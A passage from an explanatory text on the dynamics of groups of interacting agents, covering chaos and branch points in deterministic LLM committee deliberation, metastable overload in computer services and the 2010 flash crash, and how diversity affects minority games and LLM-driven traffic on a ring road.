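| Different models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles increased the divergence when all the agents ran on the same model but reduced it when they ran on different models, so diversity had no consistent effect. Shortening the agents' memory from the usual 15 most recent arguments to three lowered the slope for all four questions on which Shimao and colleagues tried it, which suggests that repeatedly reusing old arguments helps small differences grow.

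### Where a discussion branches

A language model generates one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Without randomness, it always picks the token with the highest score. If the top two scores are almost equal, a tiny change in the calculation can reverse their order. The model then picks a different token, and everything it generates afterwards is based on the changed text.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, studied these near-ties in a five-agent committee running on the same Qwen model. After confirming that they could replay a discussion exactly, they altered the model's internal activity while it was choosing one token and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. It changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at near-ties (11.8%) and in none of 2,560 trials where the leading token was well ahead. Some of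 the alterations were very large, but excluding the two largest sizes still left 142 changes in 3,840 trials, all at near-ties.

Altering the two best scores to bring them closer together changed the text in 43% of trials, while an equal alteration that moved them apart changed it in 2.5%.

Many wording changes do not affect a decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected 15 altered discussions and ran them to the end of round 20. The text remained different in all 15, but preferences or decisions changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three of those. Because they chose discussions that had already branched, these figures do not measure how often a random disturbance would change a committee's decision. The study also did not compare the committee with a single model, where changing an early token could have similar effects.

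### Is divergence in text chaos?

The Lyapunov exponent describes how arbitrarily small differences grow, but two different transcripts must differ by at least one token. The numbers inside the model can differ by smaller amounts, though rounding sets a minimum there too. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made extremely small changes to the numerical form of prompts given to single language models. Most changes had no effect on the model's final internal state, but a few caused sudden jumps. Near a tie between two tokens, about 16% of neighbouring points on a very fine grid produced different winning tokens. The researchers call this region chaotic, but they measured how errors grow through the layers of one calculation, not over repeated rounds of interaction.

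A more formal objection is that a deterministic committee that sees a limited amount of past text has a finite number of possible states. If the discussion continued forever, it would have to return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, which true chaos never does. This matters little in practice because the number of states is so large. If the agents could see fifteen messages of 100 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the number of possible texts would have more than 7,000 digits. Every computer simulation of chaos has the same limitation, because computers store numbers with a finite number of digits.

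More seriously, differences can grow for a while in systems that are not chaotic. Two balls released on either side of a mountain ridge move apart faster and faster at first, then each comes to rest in its own valley. Two versions of a committee might separate in the same way, with one settling on option A and the other on option B. In a chaotic system, small differences would keep growing wherever they began, including late in the discussion. Twenty rounds are too few to tell these possibilities apart, and steady growth can look much like exponential growth over so short a period. The repeated runs on commercial models are even harder to interpret because new variation may enter in every round.

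Shimao and colleagues describe their slope as a practical index of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos. Their deterministic experiment shows that a discussion can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on wording that should make no difference. Longer discussions, with new small changes introduced at different rounds, would test for chaos better. The two Qwen studies used a small model released in 2024, so current models may behave differently.

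### What stays predictable

A chaotic system's range can be easy to calculate. In the two-resource example with σ = 0.35, the highest possible value of ρ is 0.935, so the fraction on resource 1 cannot exceed 93.5% after the first step. A report of 93.5% leads 3% of agents to choose resource 1, and no lower report produces a smaller share, so after two steps the fraction stays between 3% and 93.5%. An operator could use this range to decide how much capacity to install without knowing when the peaks will come.

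Long-run averages can be predictable as well. In the rock-paper-scissors model, dividing the learning equation by xᵢ shows that the logarithm of a move's probability grows at a rate equal to that move's payoff minus the player's average payoff. If no probability drifts towards zero, the logarithm stays bounded, so its long-run average growth rate is zero. All three moves must then earn the same on average, which requires the opponent to use each a third of the time in the long run. The players' average payoffs therefore equal those at the Nash equilibrium, even though their strategies never settle there. As Sato and colleagues point out, payoffs vary more than they would at the equilibrium, so a cautious player would still prefer it.

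The size of fluctuations may be easier to forecast than their direction. In the many-player games, Sanders and colleagues found that calm and turbulent periods each tended to cluster, as they do in financial markets. Recent turbulence could therefore help predict further turbulence, but not which players would gain. All these forecasts rely on the rules staying the same. If a system has several separate patterns of long-run motion, its averages may also depend on where it started.

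For a committee of LLM agents, the corresponding quantity is the share of equivalent wordings that lead to each decision. Running one version of the question gives almost no information about this share. If the true share is 40%, an estimate from 20 independently chosen versions has a typical error of about 11 percentage points, and reducing that error to 2.5 points would take nearly 400 versions.

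## Metastable states and sudden collective shifts

A group in a *metastable state* stays near one fixed point for a very long time and recovers from small disturbances, but a rare fluctuation or a large enough shock can suddenly move it to a different state. Because the group looks calm, its unpredictability is harder to see than that of a chaotic system, which never settles. A forecast of no change is right almost every day but misses the shift, which is the event that matters. Measuring the present state more precisely helps little, because the fluctuation or shock that will cause the shift has not happened yet.

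In an equation without randomness or shocks, a metastable state is the same as a stable fixed point. The two differ only when something can push the system out of that state. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) defines metastability for systems that move at random between states. Such a system is metastable if it has two or more separate groups of states, and moving from one group to another takes far longer on average than reaching one of the groups from a state outside them.

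### Stuck with the worse option

Positive feedback can create two such groups. Suppose agents choose between two data stores, each of which answers faster when more agents use it, because it keeps recently requested data ready. If a fraction f of agents use store 1, each of them gets a benefit of 10f, while each agent using store 2 gets 6(1 − f). Every agent would get 10 if all of them used store 1, compared with 6 if all of them used store 2. But when all of them are on store 2, an agent that moves alone gets almost nothing. With exact information, no agent gains by moving to store 1 until 37.5% of agents use it.

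If agents see the payoffs with random errors, as in the Huberman-Hogg model, there are always some who pick the less popular store by mistake. With an uncertainty σ of 2, the fixed points have about 2%, 26% and almost 100% of agents on store 1. The 26% point is a tipping point. If the share starts below it, it drifts back to 2%, and if it starts above, it rises to almost 100%.

Agents that read an old report tend to go where the group already was. They therefore don't overshoot as they do when avoiding a crowd, and delay does not make either end oscillate.

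### A long wait and a quick change

In *Persistence of Nonoptimal Strategies* (1989), Ceccatto and Huberman worked out how long a group stays in the worse state. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Diversity and Collective Action*, explain the method using an *optimality function*,

Ω(f) = ∫₀ᶠ [x − ρ(x)] dx,

where ρ is again the probability of choosing option 1. The expression in brackets is positive when more agents leave option 1 than join it, so the group always tends to move downhill on a graph of Ω. Stable fixed points lie at the bottoms of valleys, and the tipping point is the top of the ridge between them. In the long run, a group of n agents is at f with a probability proportional to e^(−nΩ(f)), which makes the deepest valley by far the most likely place to find a large group.

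A group in the shallower valley can leave only if many agents make mistakes in the same direction before others correct them. The average wait is

T = constant × e^(nh/σ),

where h is the height of the ridge above the valley floor and σ measures how imperfect the agents' information is. For the two data stores, the rates at which single agents arrive and leave imply that each additional 100 agents multiplies the wait by several thousand. With perfect information the group would never leave, since the first few agents to move would only lose by it.

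Once the group has passed the tipping point, every agent that switches gives the others more reason to follow. The time the group takes to switch grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, n, so 10,000 agents need about twice as long as 100. Even a large group that has stayed in one state for a long time can therefore change almost at once.

Huberman and Glance tested the theory on a group that shares the benefits of its members' work. Each contribution is worth b = 2.5 to the group, divided equally, and costs the contributor c = 1. In a group of 12, contributors get back only 0.21 from their own contribution. They may still contribute, because they expect this to encourage others. In the model, agents contribute when the fraction they perceive as contributing exceeds

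f_crit = (nc − b) / (Hα(b − c)),

where H is how far ahead they look. With H = 9.5 and α = 1, the threshold is 25% for six agents and 67% for twelve.

The researchers merged two cooperating groups of six. Attempts to contribute failed 7% of the time, so agents occasionally saw much less cooperation than the others intended. In one run, all or nearly all of the twelve kept contributing for almost 4,000 time steps, then suddenly stopped. Cooperation lasted about 5,000 steps on average, but individual runs ranged from under 1,000 to over 10,000. Raising the failure rate to 9% cut the typical duration to hundreds of steps.

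We would expect such a wide range if the chance of collapse were the same at every step. With an average wait of 5,000 steps, 18% of groups would collapse within the first 1,000 and 14% would survive beyond 10,000. A group that had cooperated for 10,000 steps would be as likely to collapse at the next step as it was at the first.

The state that lasts longer is not necessarily the better one. Apart from errors, the twelve agents each earned 1.5 while they all contributed and nothing after they stopped. Huberman and Glance call the state without contributions "optimal" because it has the deeper valley.

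### Overload that outlasts its cause

Nathan Bronson and colleagues applied the idea to large computer services in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a *metastable failure*, a temporary event overloads a service, and feedback within the service keeps it overloaded after the event ends. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but objected that such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

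Suppose a server can process 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Clients give up on a request after one second and try again, up to two more times. The server handles requests in order of arrival, including those the clients have abandoned. If it stalls for two seconds, every request times out, and by the end of the stall retries have raised the load from 80 to 240 requests a second.

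| | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total load | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| First second of the stall | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Last second of the stall | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 |
| After the stall | 80 | 160 | 240 | 0 |

When the server resumes, 80 attempts from the first second and 160 from the next are waiting. At 100 a second, this backlog takes 2.4 seconds to process, and each answer arrives after the client has given up. All the requests therefore keep generating retries, and the queue grows by 140 a second. A one-second stall would have left only 80 requests waiting, and the server would have answered them just in time to avoid any retries.

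Fixing the cause of the stall does not help, because the server is already working at full speed. Turning away half the clients is not enough either, since 40 new requests a second, each tried three times, still produce 120 attempts, and the server can handle only 100. New requests have to fall below 33 a second for the queue to shrink. Once fewer than 100 attempts are waiting, answers arrive in time, the retries stop, and operators can let the other clients back in. Switching off retries would also work, because the load would immediately drop to 80 requests a second.

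*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version of this limit. A service always recovers from a temporary trigger if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load or reduce the capacity. For the server, this limit is 100/3, or about 33 requests a second. Guaranteeing recovery at 80 requests a second would require a capacity of more than 240, most of it idle on a normal day. Operators accept the risk because it saves money. In the paper's example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second serves 3,000 because a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle.

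In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, the length of the queue determined whether a server recovered from a surge in load. The server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5, and its clients timed out after five seconds and retried up to five times. The load was then raised to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck when the simulation ended, half an hour after the surge. A full queue of 150 means a wait of 15 seconds, three times the clients' timeout, while a full queue of 35 means a wait of 3.5 seconds. The shorter queue rejects more requests, but the server can answer the ones it accepts before the clients time out.

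There may be a better remedy than cutting the load. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to parts that each try to correct a disturbance and make it worse for one another. Clients retry to get an answer, and the server works through its queue, but the retries fill the queue and the delay causes more retries. The paper proposes a separate queue for first attempts, which the server handles before any retries. In the example above, the 80 first attempts a second fit within the capacity of 100, so clients would get prompt answers again within a few seconds of the stall. The paper also describes an incident at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers oscillated, so a metastable failure does not always look like an overload.

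*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model server that handles three requests per round and sends copies of waiting requests back into the queue when more than four are waiting. The server recovers from a burst of eight requests, but after a burst of ten it keeps processing three copies a round forever, even if no new requests arrive. The paper proves that a service of this kind can get stuck only if it has a feedback cycle. Without one, its output depends only on a limited number of recent inputs, so two copies of the service with different pasts behave identically once they have received the same inputs for long enough. A cycle is not sufficient, because an ordinary queue has one and still empties.

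Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. These included at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators reduced the load in more than half. Engineers' mistakes, including hidden software bugs, triggered about 45%. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, though one lasted three days. Companies publish reports mainly on serious failures, often with few details, so the survey cannot show how often services enter such a state and escape quickly. It also predates the Amazon outage of October 2025, in which the lease system stayed overloaded after the database it needed had recovered.

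### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. That September, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US shares and futures, published a joint report on the episode. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market, and the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.

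| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought some of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
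| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, were rapidly trading contracts with each other. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared.

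A second problem developed in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically after the sharp price movements, and others offered much worse prices or stopped trading. With few real offers left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be used. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

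Quotes from the New York Stock Exchange also reached the public data feed late, and the delay grew as traffic increased. Nanex, a market data company, argued that while prices were falling, these old quotes made New York appear to offer the best price and drew sell orders there. The official report did not find that the delays were a main cause, partly because many of the fastest firms bought data directly from the exchanges. However, it noted that discrepancies in the data gave some firms a reason to stop trading.

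CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, disputed the emphasis on the fund company. It said the program accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined the trading records and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their usual pattern as prices fell. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders he never meant to be filled, a practice known as spoofing. Regulators said these orders had contributed to the crash, and Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the orders and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the official explanation of a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market.

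The evidence for crowding is strongest in individual shares, where many firms withdrew at about the same time because their systems responded to the same price movements. Feedback also played a part in the futures market, but its delay probably mattered less. The selling program used volume figures up to a minute old, but it would have sold faster as volume rose even with current figures. The late New York quotes seem to have led more traders to withdraw, but not to have started the fall.

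The evidence for metastability is mixed. A market with few waiting buyers resembles a server running close to capacity, in that a shock it could normally absorb may start a self-reinforcing decline. Prices also rose after the five-second pause even though the fund company still had about half of its contracts to sell, which suggests that interrupting the feedback mattered more than removing the original pressure. But the low prices lasted only minutes, whereas the overloaded server would remain stuck until somebody intervened. The pause may have prevented a longer collapse, but there is no way to test this.

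### Warning signs and false alarms

In some systems, a fixed point becomes less stable before it disappears. Small disturbances then take longer to fade, an effect known as *critical slowing down*. If disturbances fade at a rate r per minute, readings taken a minute apart have a correlation of e^(−r), and the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/r. As r falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 37% to 90% and the variance grows tenfold. Scheffer and colleagues (2009) proposed rising correlation and rising variance as general early-warning signals for sudden shifts in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets.

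These signals depend on conditions changing slowly enough to measure. In Huberman and Glance's group of twelve, cooperation ended by chance while conditions stayed the same, so nothing would have lowered r beforehand. The server likewise received a steady 80 requests a second until it stalled. Rising variance can also be a false alarm, for example when outside disturbances become larger.

Studying only systems that collapsed makes warning signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that could collapse only by chance, with no gradual loss of stability. The usual warning signals appeared more often in the runs that collapsed than in the runs as a whole. A signal found by looking back from a known collapse may therefore be much less useful for forecasting.

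Researchers also disagree about whether there were warning signs before the flash crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) reported that VPIN, their measure of imbalance between buying and selling, had been unusually high for at least an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that VPIN peaked after the crash, and that it predicted short-term volatility poorly once they allowed for trading activity.

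The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, because a more sensitive threshold catches more shifts but also raises more false alarms. When shifts are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a service fails once a year, and an hourly check detects 90% of failures but gives a false alarm 1% of the time. It will raise about 88 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

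Engineers who know a service's rules can calculate the point at which it becomes more likely to get stuck than to recover. For Isaacs and colleagues' server with the longer queue, running at its normal load, that point came when about 40 requests were in the queue and at least 30 more were waiting to be retried. An operator could monitor both numbers directly, but could not use them to predict a shock. The calculation also simplifies the timing of requests. A more realistic emulation of the same failure ended with a share of retries 20% higher than in the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues note that such predictions have little practical value to operators until tests on the real service confirm them.

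## Diversity and changing strategies

In the experiment with nine jobs and two servers, some groups of agents did better when each agent received a different random number. Lasting differences between agents can also stabilise a group, because fewer agents then make the same move at once. But some differences do not have this effect, and in one recent experiment small differences between drivers grew into traffic jams.

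Agents can differ in their *information*, *decision rules* or *goals*. One program may read a report two minutes old while another reads one six minutes old. Given the same report, one program may move whenever the other server looks less busy, while another moves only when the gap exceeds ten users. One program's goal may be to get fast answers, and another's may be to reach data that only server A holds. Cooperation could fail in Hogg's model because sharing a goal did not give agents the same information.

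### Different delays and different preferences

As in the queue models, a spread of delays is never more destabilising than a constant delay with the same average. Bernard and Crauste (2014) proved this in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* for equations like the agents', provided that very long delays are rare enough. For the payoffs in the earlier worked example, where the response strength s is 3.4, any such mixture of delays is therefore stable if its average is less than 0.57 time units. A wider spread usually makes the system more stable, but Bernard and Crauste note exceptions.

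Mixtures can also be stable far above this limit. Suppose a fraction p of agents has current information and the rest have information of age τ. A small departure u from the fixed point then follows

du/dt = −α(1 + ps)u(t) − α(1 − p)s·u(t−τ).

Oscillations cannot persist, however long the delay, if the immediate correction is at least as strong as the delayed one. This requires the fraction p of agents with current information to be at least (s − 1)/(2s). With s = 3.4, that is about 35% of agents, however old the other agents' information is.

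A group can settle even when no agent has recent information. If agents are spread evenly over 100 delays from 5 to 45 units, the same kind of calculation shows that the fixed point is stable when s is below about 3.8. The average delay is 25 units, more than forty times the critical delay for a uniform group. During any swing, some agents react to reports from its peak and others to reports from its trough, so their corrections largely cancel.

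Agents can also differ in their preferences. Suppose each agent adds a fixed personal bonus, positive or negative, to the payoff of resource 1. Agents with large bonuses rarely switch resources, so a change in the report moves only those who are close to indifferent. If the bonuses follow a bell curve centred on zero, they affect the group in the same way as larger random errors. In the worked example, bonuses with a standard deviation of 1 would make the fixed point stable at every delay, but would also move it from 70% of agents on resource 1 to 64%, further from the best division of 75%.

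Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, proved that differing preferences also move the fixed point and lower performance in their own model with infinitely many agents. They avoided this by giving agents different switching costs instead. Each agent then needs a different minimum gain before it switches, which spreads out the response to an imbalance. The fixed point stays where it was because no agent has a reason to switch once the payoffs are equal. They also proved that this version is a contraction, so it always converges.

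### Rewarding the strategies that earn more

A designer may not know in advance which mixture will be stable. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, Hogg and Huberman proposed a reward mechanism that lets the agents find a stable one. Each agent has a strategy, such as using information of a particular age, and may occasionally switch to another. The *strategy mix* is the set of fractions fᵢ of agents using each strategy i.

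As Youssefmir and Huberman set out the equations, agents reconsider their strategies at a rate γ, separately from the rate α at which they reconsider their resources. An agent that does so picks strategy i with probability

ηᵢ = (total payoff of agents using strategy i) / (total payoff of all agents),

and the strategy mix changes according to

dfᵢ/dt = γ(ηᵢ − fᵢ).

Suppose 10% of agents use a strategy that earns them 6 each, while everyone else earns 5. The average payoff is 5.1, so these agents receive 0.6/5.1 = 11.8% of the total. With γ = 1, the strategy's share of the population initially rises by 1.8 percentage points per unit of time. The share of a strategy that earns the average payoff stays constant.

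The strategy mix then affects how agents use the resources. If strategy i uses information of age τᵢ, the fraction f on resource 1 follows

df/dt = α(Σ fᵢ ρ(f(t−τᵢ)) − f),

which is the basic delay equation with the single old report replaced by a weighted average over all the strategies.

When most agents share one delay, they tend to arrive at a resource together and find it crowded. Agents with a different delay can arrive when it is less crowded and earn more, so others copy them until most agents no longer arrive together. This turns an almost uniform population into a varied one, even though nothing in these equations rewards diversity directly. Hogg and Huberman also calculated the minimum diversity needed for stability.

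This mechanism ended the chaos in Youssefmir and Huberman's run, described earlier, in which 99% of agents started with information five units old. The agents could switch at a rate of γ = 1 among 100 strategies, with delays evenly spaced from 5 to 45 units, and the use of resource 1 settled at a constant level. Such systems returned to equilibrium after Hogg and Huberman suddenly disturbed them.

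### Why the bursts return

That example came from equations for an unlimited number of agents. Youssefmir and Huberman then simulated 5,000 individual agents with the same payoffs and delays. They started 80% of them on the shortest delay and stopped agents from leaving any strategy that had fewer than five users. The system settled as before, but every so often the use of resource 1 swung widely for a while and then settled again.

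This happens because the reward mechanism stops favouring any strategy once it has brought the system to a fixed point. There, old and new reports contain the same figures, so agents earn the same whatever the age of their information. They go on switching strategies, but the mix drifts at random. Many mixes are stable, so the drift does no harm at first, but it may eventually carry the mix into an unstable region. Oscillations then begin, some strategies earn more than others again, and the reward mechanism pushes the mix back towards a stable region.

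Larger populations also drift, but more slowly. Suppose half of N agents use a certain strategy and all strategies pay the same. After a time t, chance will typically have changed this fraction by about √(γt/2N). For 2,000 agents with γ = 0.2, a drift of ten percentage points takes about 200 time units, and doubling the population doubles this time. The average time to leave a metastable state, by contrast, grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the population tends to return to that state after each chance movement away from it.

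Youssefmir and Huberman examined the effect of γ in a simpler simulation, with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5 units. Bursts were frequent but short at γ = 0.2, and rarer but longer at γ = 0.01. By the estimate above, the same drift of ten points would take 4,000 time units at γ = 0.01. Switching causes the drift and also corrects it, so changing γ cannot make bursts both rare and short.

Bursts also appeared when all 5,000 agents used information 10 time units old and their 20 strategies differed only in how strongly they favoured one resource. Agents who sometimes pick a strategy at random can make bursts more or less common. Random choice moves the mix towards equal use of every strategy, and Youssefmir and Huberman note that this produces more bursts if the equal mix is unstable. By the same reasoning, random choice should make bursts less common if the equal mix is well inside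 the stable region.

Patzelt and Pawelzik (2012), in *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets*, found a related problem in a model market where each trader has a fixed random rule for when to buy and sell. Traders who profit then have more money to trade with, and this shift in wealth removes predictable price changes. When traders responded to outside information, only small, ordinary fluctuations remained. When they responded to the market's own recent price movements, typical fluctuations also shrank, but very large ones still occurred occasionally, with a distribution similar to that of changes in the Dow Jones share index since 1900.

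In the market model, large price changes tended to follow patterns that had not occurred for a long time and to which the market was no longer adapted. Across a wide range of settings, the more the traders had reduced the average fluctuation, the more extreme the remaining fluctuations were. Here too, the agents' success removes the information that keeps them adapted. But the model is not evidence that real crashes happen this way, since Patzelt and Pawelzik did not identify the patterns that came before large movements in any real market.

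### Rules that are too clever

In *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989), Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman used simulations to test the theory of computational ecologies. Mixed populations were steadier than uniform ones, but overly clever decision rules caused chaos.

A simple calculation shows that a more sophisticated rule can make the system less stable. Suppose each agent estimates the present use of resource 1 by extending the latest reported trend in a straight line across the delay. This improves an agent's estimate if the trend is slow, but only as long as the other agents' reactions do not change it. If all agents use the rule, they react to the speed of a change as well as its size, so they correct more strongly for fast swings. For the payoffs in the worked example, this lowers the critical delay from 0.57 to about 0.28.

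### The minority game

The *minority game*, which grew out of the El Farol problem, lets researchers study differences in decision rules alone. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options, each trying to be in the minority. All agents see which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are D = 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history. Each agent receives a few strategies at random, scores them by how often they would have won, and follows the one with the highest score.

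If N agents tossed coins, the variance of the number choosing one side would be 0.25N. When D is small compared with N, the agents do much worse than this because large groups of them switch tables together. In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao prevented this by giving each agent's tables random starting scores, so that agents had different initial preferences.

With 1,023 agents, two tables each and a memory of one round, about 128 agents hold any particular pair of different tables. If they all start without a preference, their scores stay equal and they all switch together. Each agent's starting scores add up to a number R, and Wong and colleagues call R divided by the number of agents the diversity. At a diversity of 1, only about three of the 128 agents switch at the same time. Over a wide range, the variance is inversely proportional to the diversity.

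Diverse starting preferences had no effect once D/N exceeded about 0.3, which for 1,023 agents means a memory of more than eight rounds. Agents with such long memories already seldom hold similar tables. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a minority game between two types of agent in which one particular proportion of the types gave the best use of resources, so more mixing is not always better.

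In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 LLM agents play the game, some running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. A single Pro agent earned 0.11 points more per round than the Flash-Lite agents. This advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, each Pro agent earned 0.33 points less per round than the Flash-Lite agents. A group of only Pro agents lost more per round than a group of only Flash-Lite agents.

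Six agents are a majority of 11, so they lose whenever all six choose the same side. This would happen to any six agents following a shared rule, however good the rule was. Giving the Pro agents private random numbers made their choices less alike in two of the three group sizes tested, but did not restore their advantage. Each setting was run only one to three times, so the point at which the advantage disappeared is uncertain.

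Choosing models from different companies may not provide enough variety. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between a share's price and its true value did not explain. These parts were more alike for pairs of more capable models, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. If the average correlation between agents is r and each has a variance of v, the variance of their average is

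(1 − r)v/N + rv.

Adding agents reduces the first term but not the second. For the seven models, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so adding more such agents could reduce the variance by at most about half.

Similar agents are not always harmful. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with LLM agents that had accurate information, prices followed true values more closely. But in markets with only LLM agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline when every agent also read commentary wrongly claiming that the stated values were 25–30% too high.

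### Seven small models and a weighted coin

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that whether diversity helps or harms depends on how scarce a resource is. Seven agents share a resource that can serve C of them at a time, with C ranging from 1 to 6. In each round, each agent either tries to use it or holds back. If no more than C agents try, those who tried win. Otherwise, those who held back win. Johnson compared five levels of agent sophistication.

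| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, with no learning |
| 2 | Identical, with learning |
| 3 | Different language models, with no learning |
| 4 | Different language models, with learning |
| 5 | As level 4, and agents also form groups with others like them |

The experiments used six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, one of them twice. Each model read a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program outside the agent used this prediction to calculate the probability that demand would stay within capacity. An agent that followed its model tried with that probability, and one that opposed it held back with that probability. Each agent learned how far to follow or oppose its model.

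When C was below about half the number of agents, the simplest level overloaded the resource least often and level 2 overloaded it most often. When C was above half, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it. The crossover was also near one half in groups of 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that sophistication is harmful when resources are scarce and helpful when they are plentiful, and advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars identical, cheap software.

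The comparison with level 1 is not a fair test of this. Johnson describes level 1 as identical language models, but its agents toss a weighted coin and try with probability C/N, so on average C of them try. Setting this probability requires knowing the capacity, C, and the number of agents, N. Agents at the other levels are told neither, and the capacity affects them only through the outside program and their wins and losses.

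We can check how much this knowledge matters without language models. The table shows how often seven agents would overload the resource if they tossed coins weighted at C/N, and how often they would with fair coins.

| Capacity C | Coin weighted at C/N | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The weighted coin does better up to a capacity of three and the fair coin from four, so the curves cross near one half even though neither group is more sophisticated than the other. Johnson's level 5 agents behaved somewhat like fair coins. About three or four of them tried even when capacity was plentiful, and at a capacity of one they overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time. The crossover may therefore mainly show that agents who try about half the time do badly when capacity is below half the number of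 agents. The cheap software for the electric cars would also need to know how many cars and charging stations there were.

Comparisons that leave out level 1 are more informative about diversity. Among agents that learned, those with different models did better under scarcity than identical agents, which could all make the same choice at once. Adding groups helped further when resources were scarce, because opposing groups limited how many agents acted alike. With 15 agents, adding groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 but increased it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10. Johnson programmed the rules for forming groups, so these results do not show that language models would form groups on their own.

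Mori and Johnson (2026) found in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that larger commercial models also overloaded a shared resource more often than smaller ones. But Chong and colleagues point out that those groups had only three or four agents, and that the comparison did not separate model size from differences in prompts and in how much the agents explored.

### Small differences on a ring road

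When agents share a server, only the total number of users matters, so one agent's unneeded move to A can cancel another's unneeded move to B. Cars in a single lane, by contrast, affect each other in sequence. If one driver slows down, the driver behind has to brake, even if someone on the other side of the road speeds up.

In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) simulated 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long, copying a 2008 experiment in which human drivers produced stop-and-go waves without any obstacle. Each car had its own LLM agent, and all the agents used the same model, GLM-4-Flash. Every half second, each agent read its car's speed and the distance to the car in front, then chose a change of speed. Its instructions were to drive steadily at about 30 km/h and never hit the car ahead, and a separate safety program could override it.

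All the cars started at the same speed and spacing, but the agents soon made slightly different choices. Ten seconds into one run, three neighbouring cars were travelling at 8.3 metres per second with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two agents chose to slow down by 0.1 metres per second and the third to speed up by 0.5. Such differences reduced some gaps until the cars behind had to brake hard, and the braking spread backwards as a wave. The average speed was 5.4 metres per second, compared with 7.8 when a standard driving formula controlled all the cars.

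Traffic could also become congested when LLM agents drove only some of the 22 cars and the rest followed the standard formula. Qi and Guan found congestion in none of three runs with two LLM drivers, three of ten with four, six of eleven with five, and all ten with six. With only ten cars on the road, traffic kept flowing even when LLM agents drove them all, because the longer gaps absorbed the differences in their driving.

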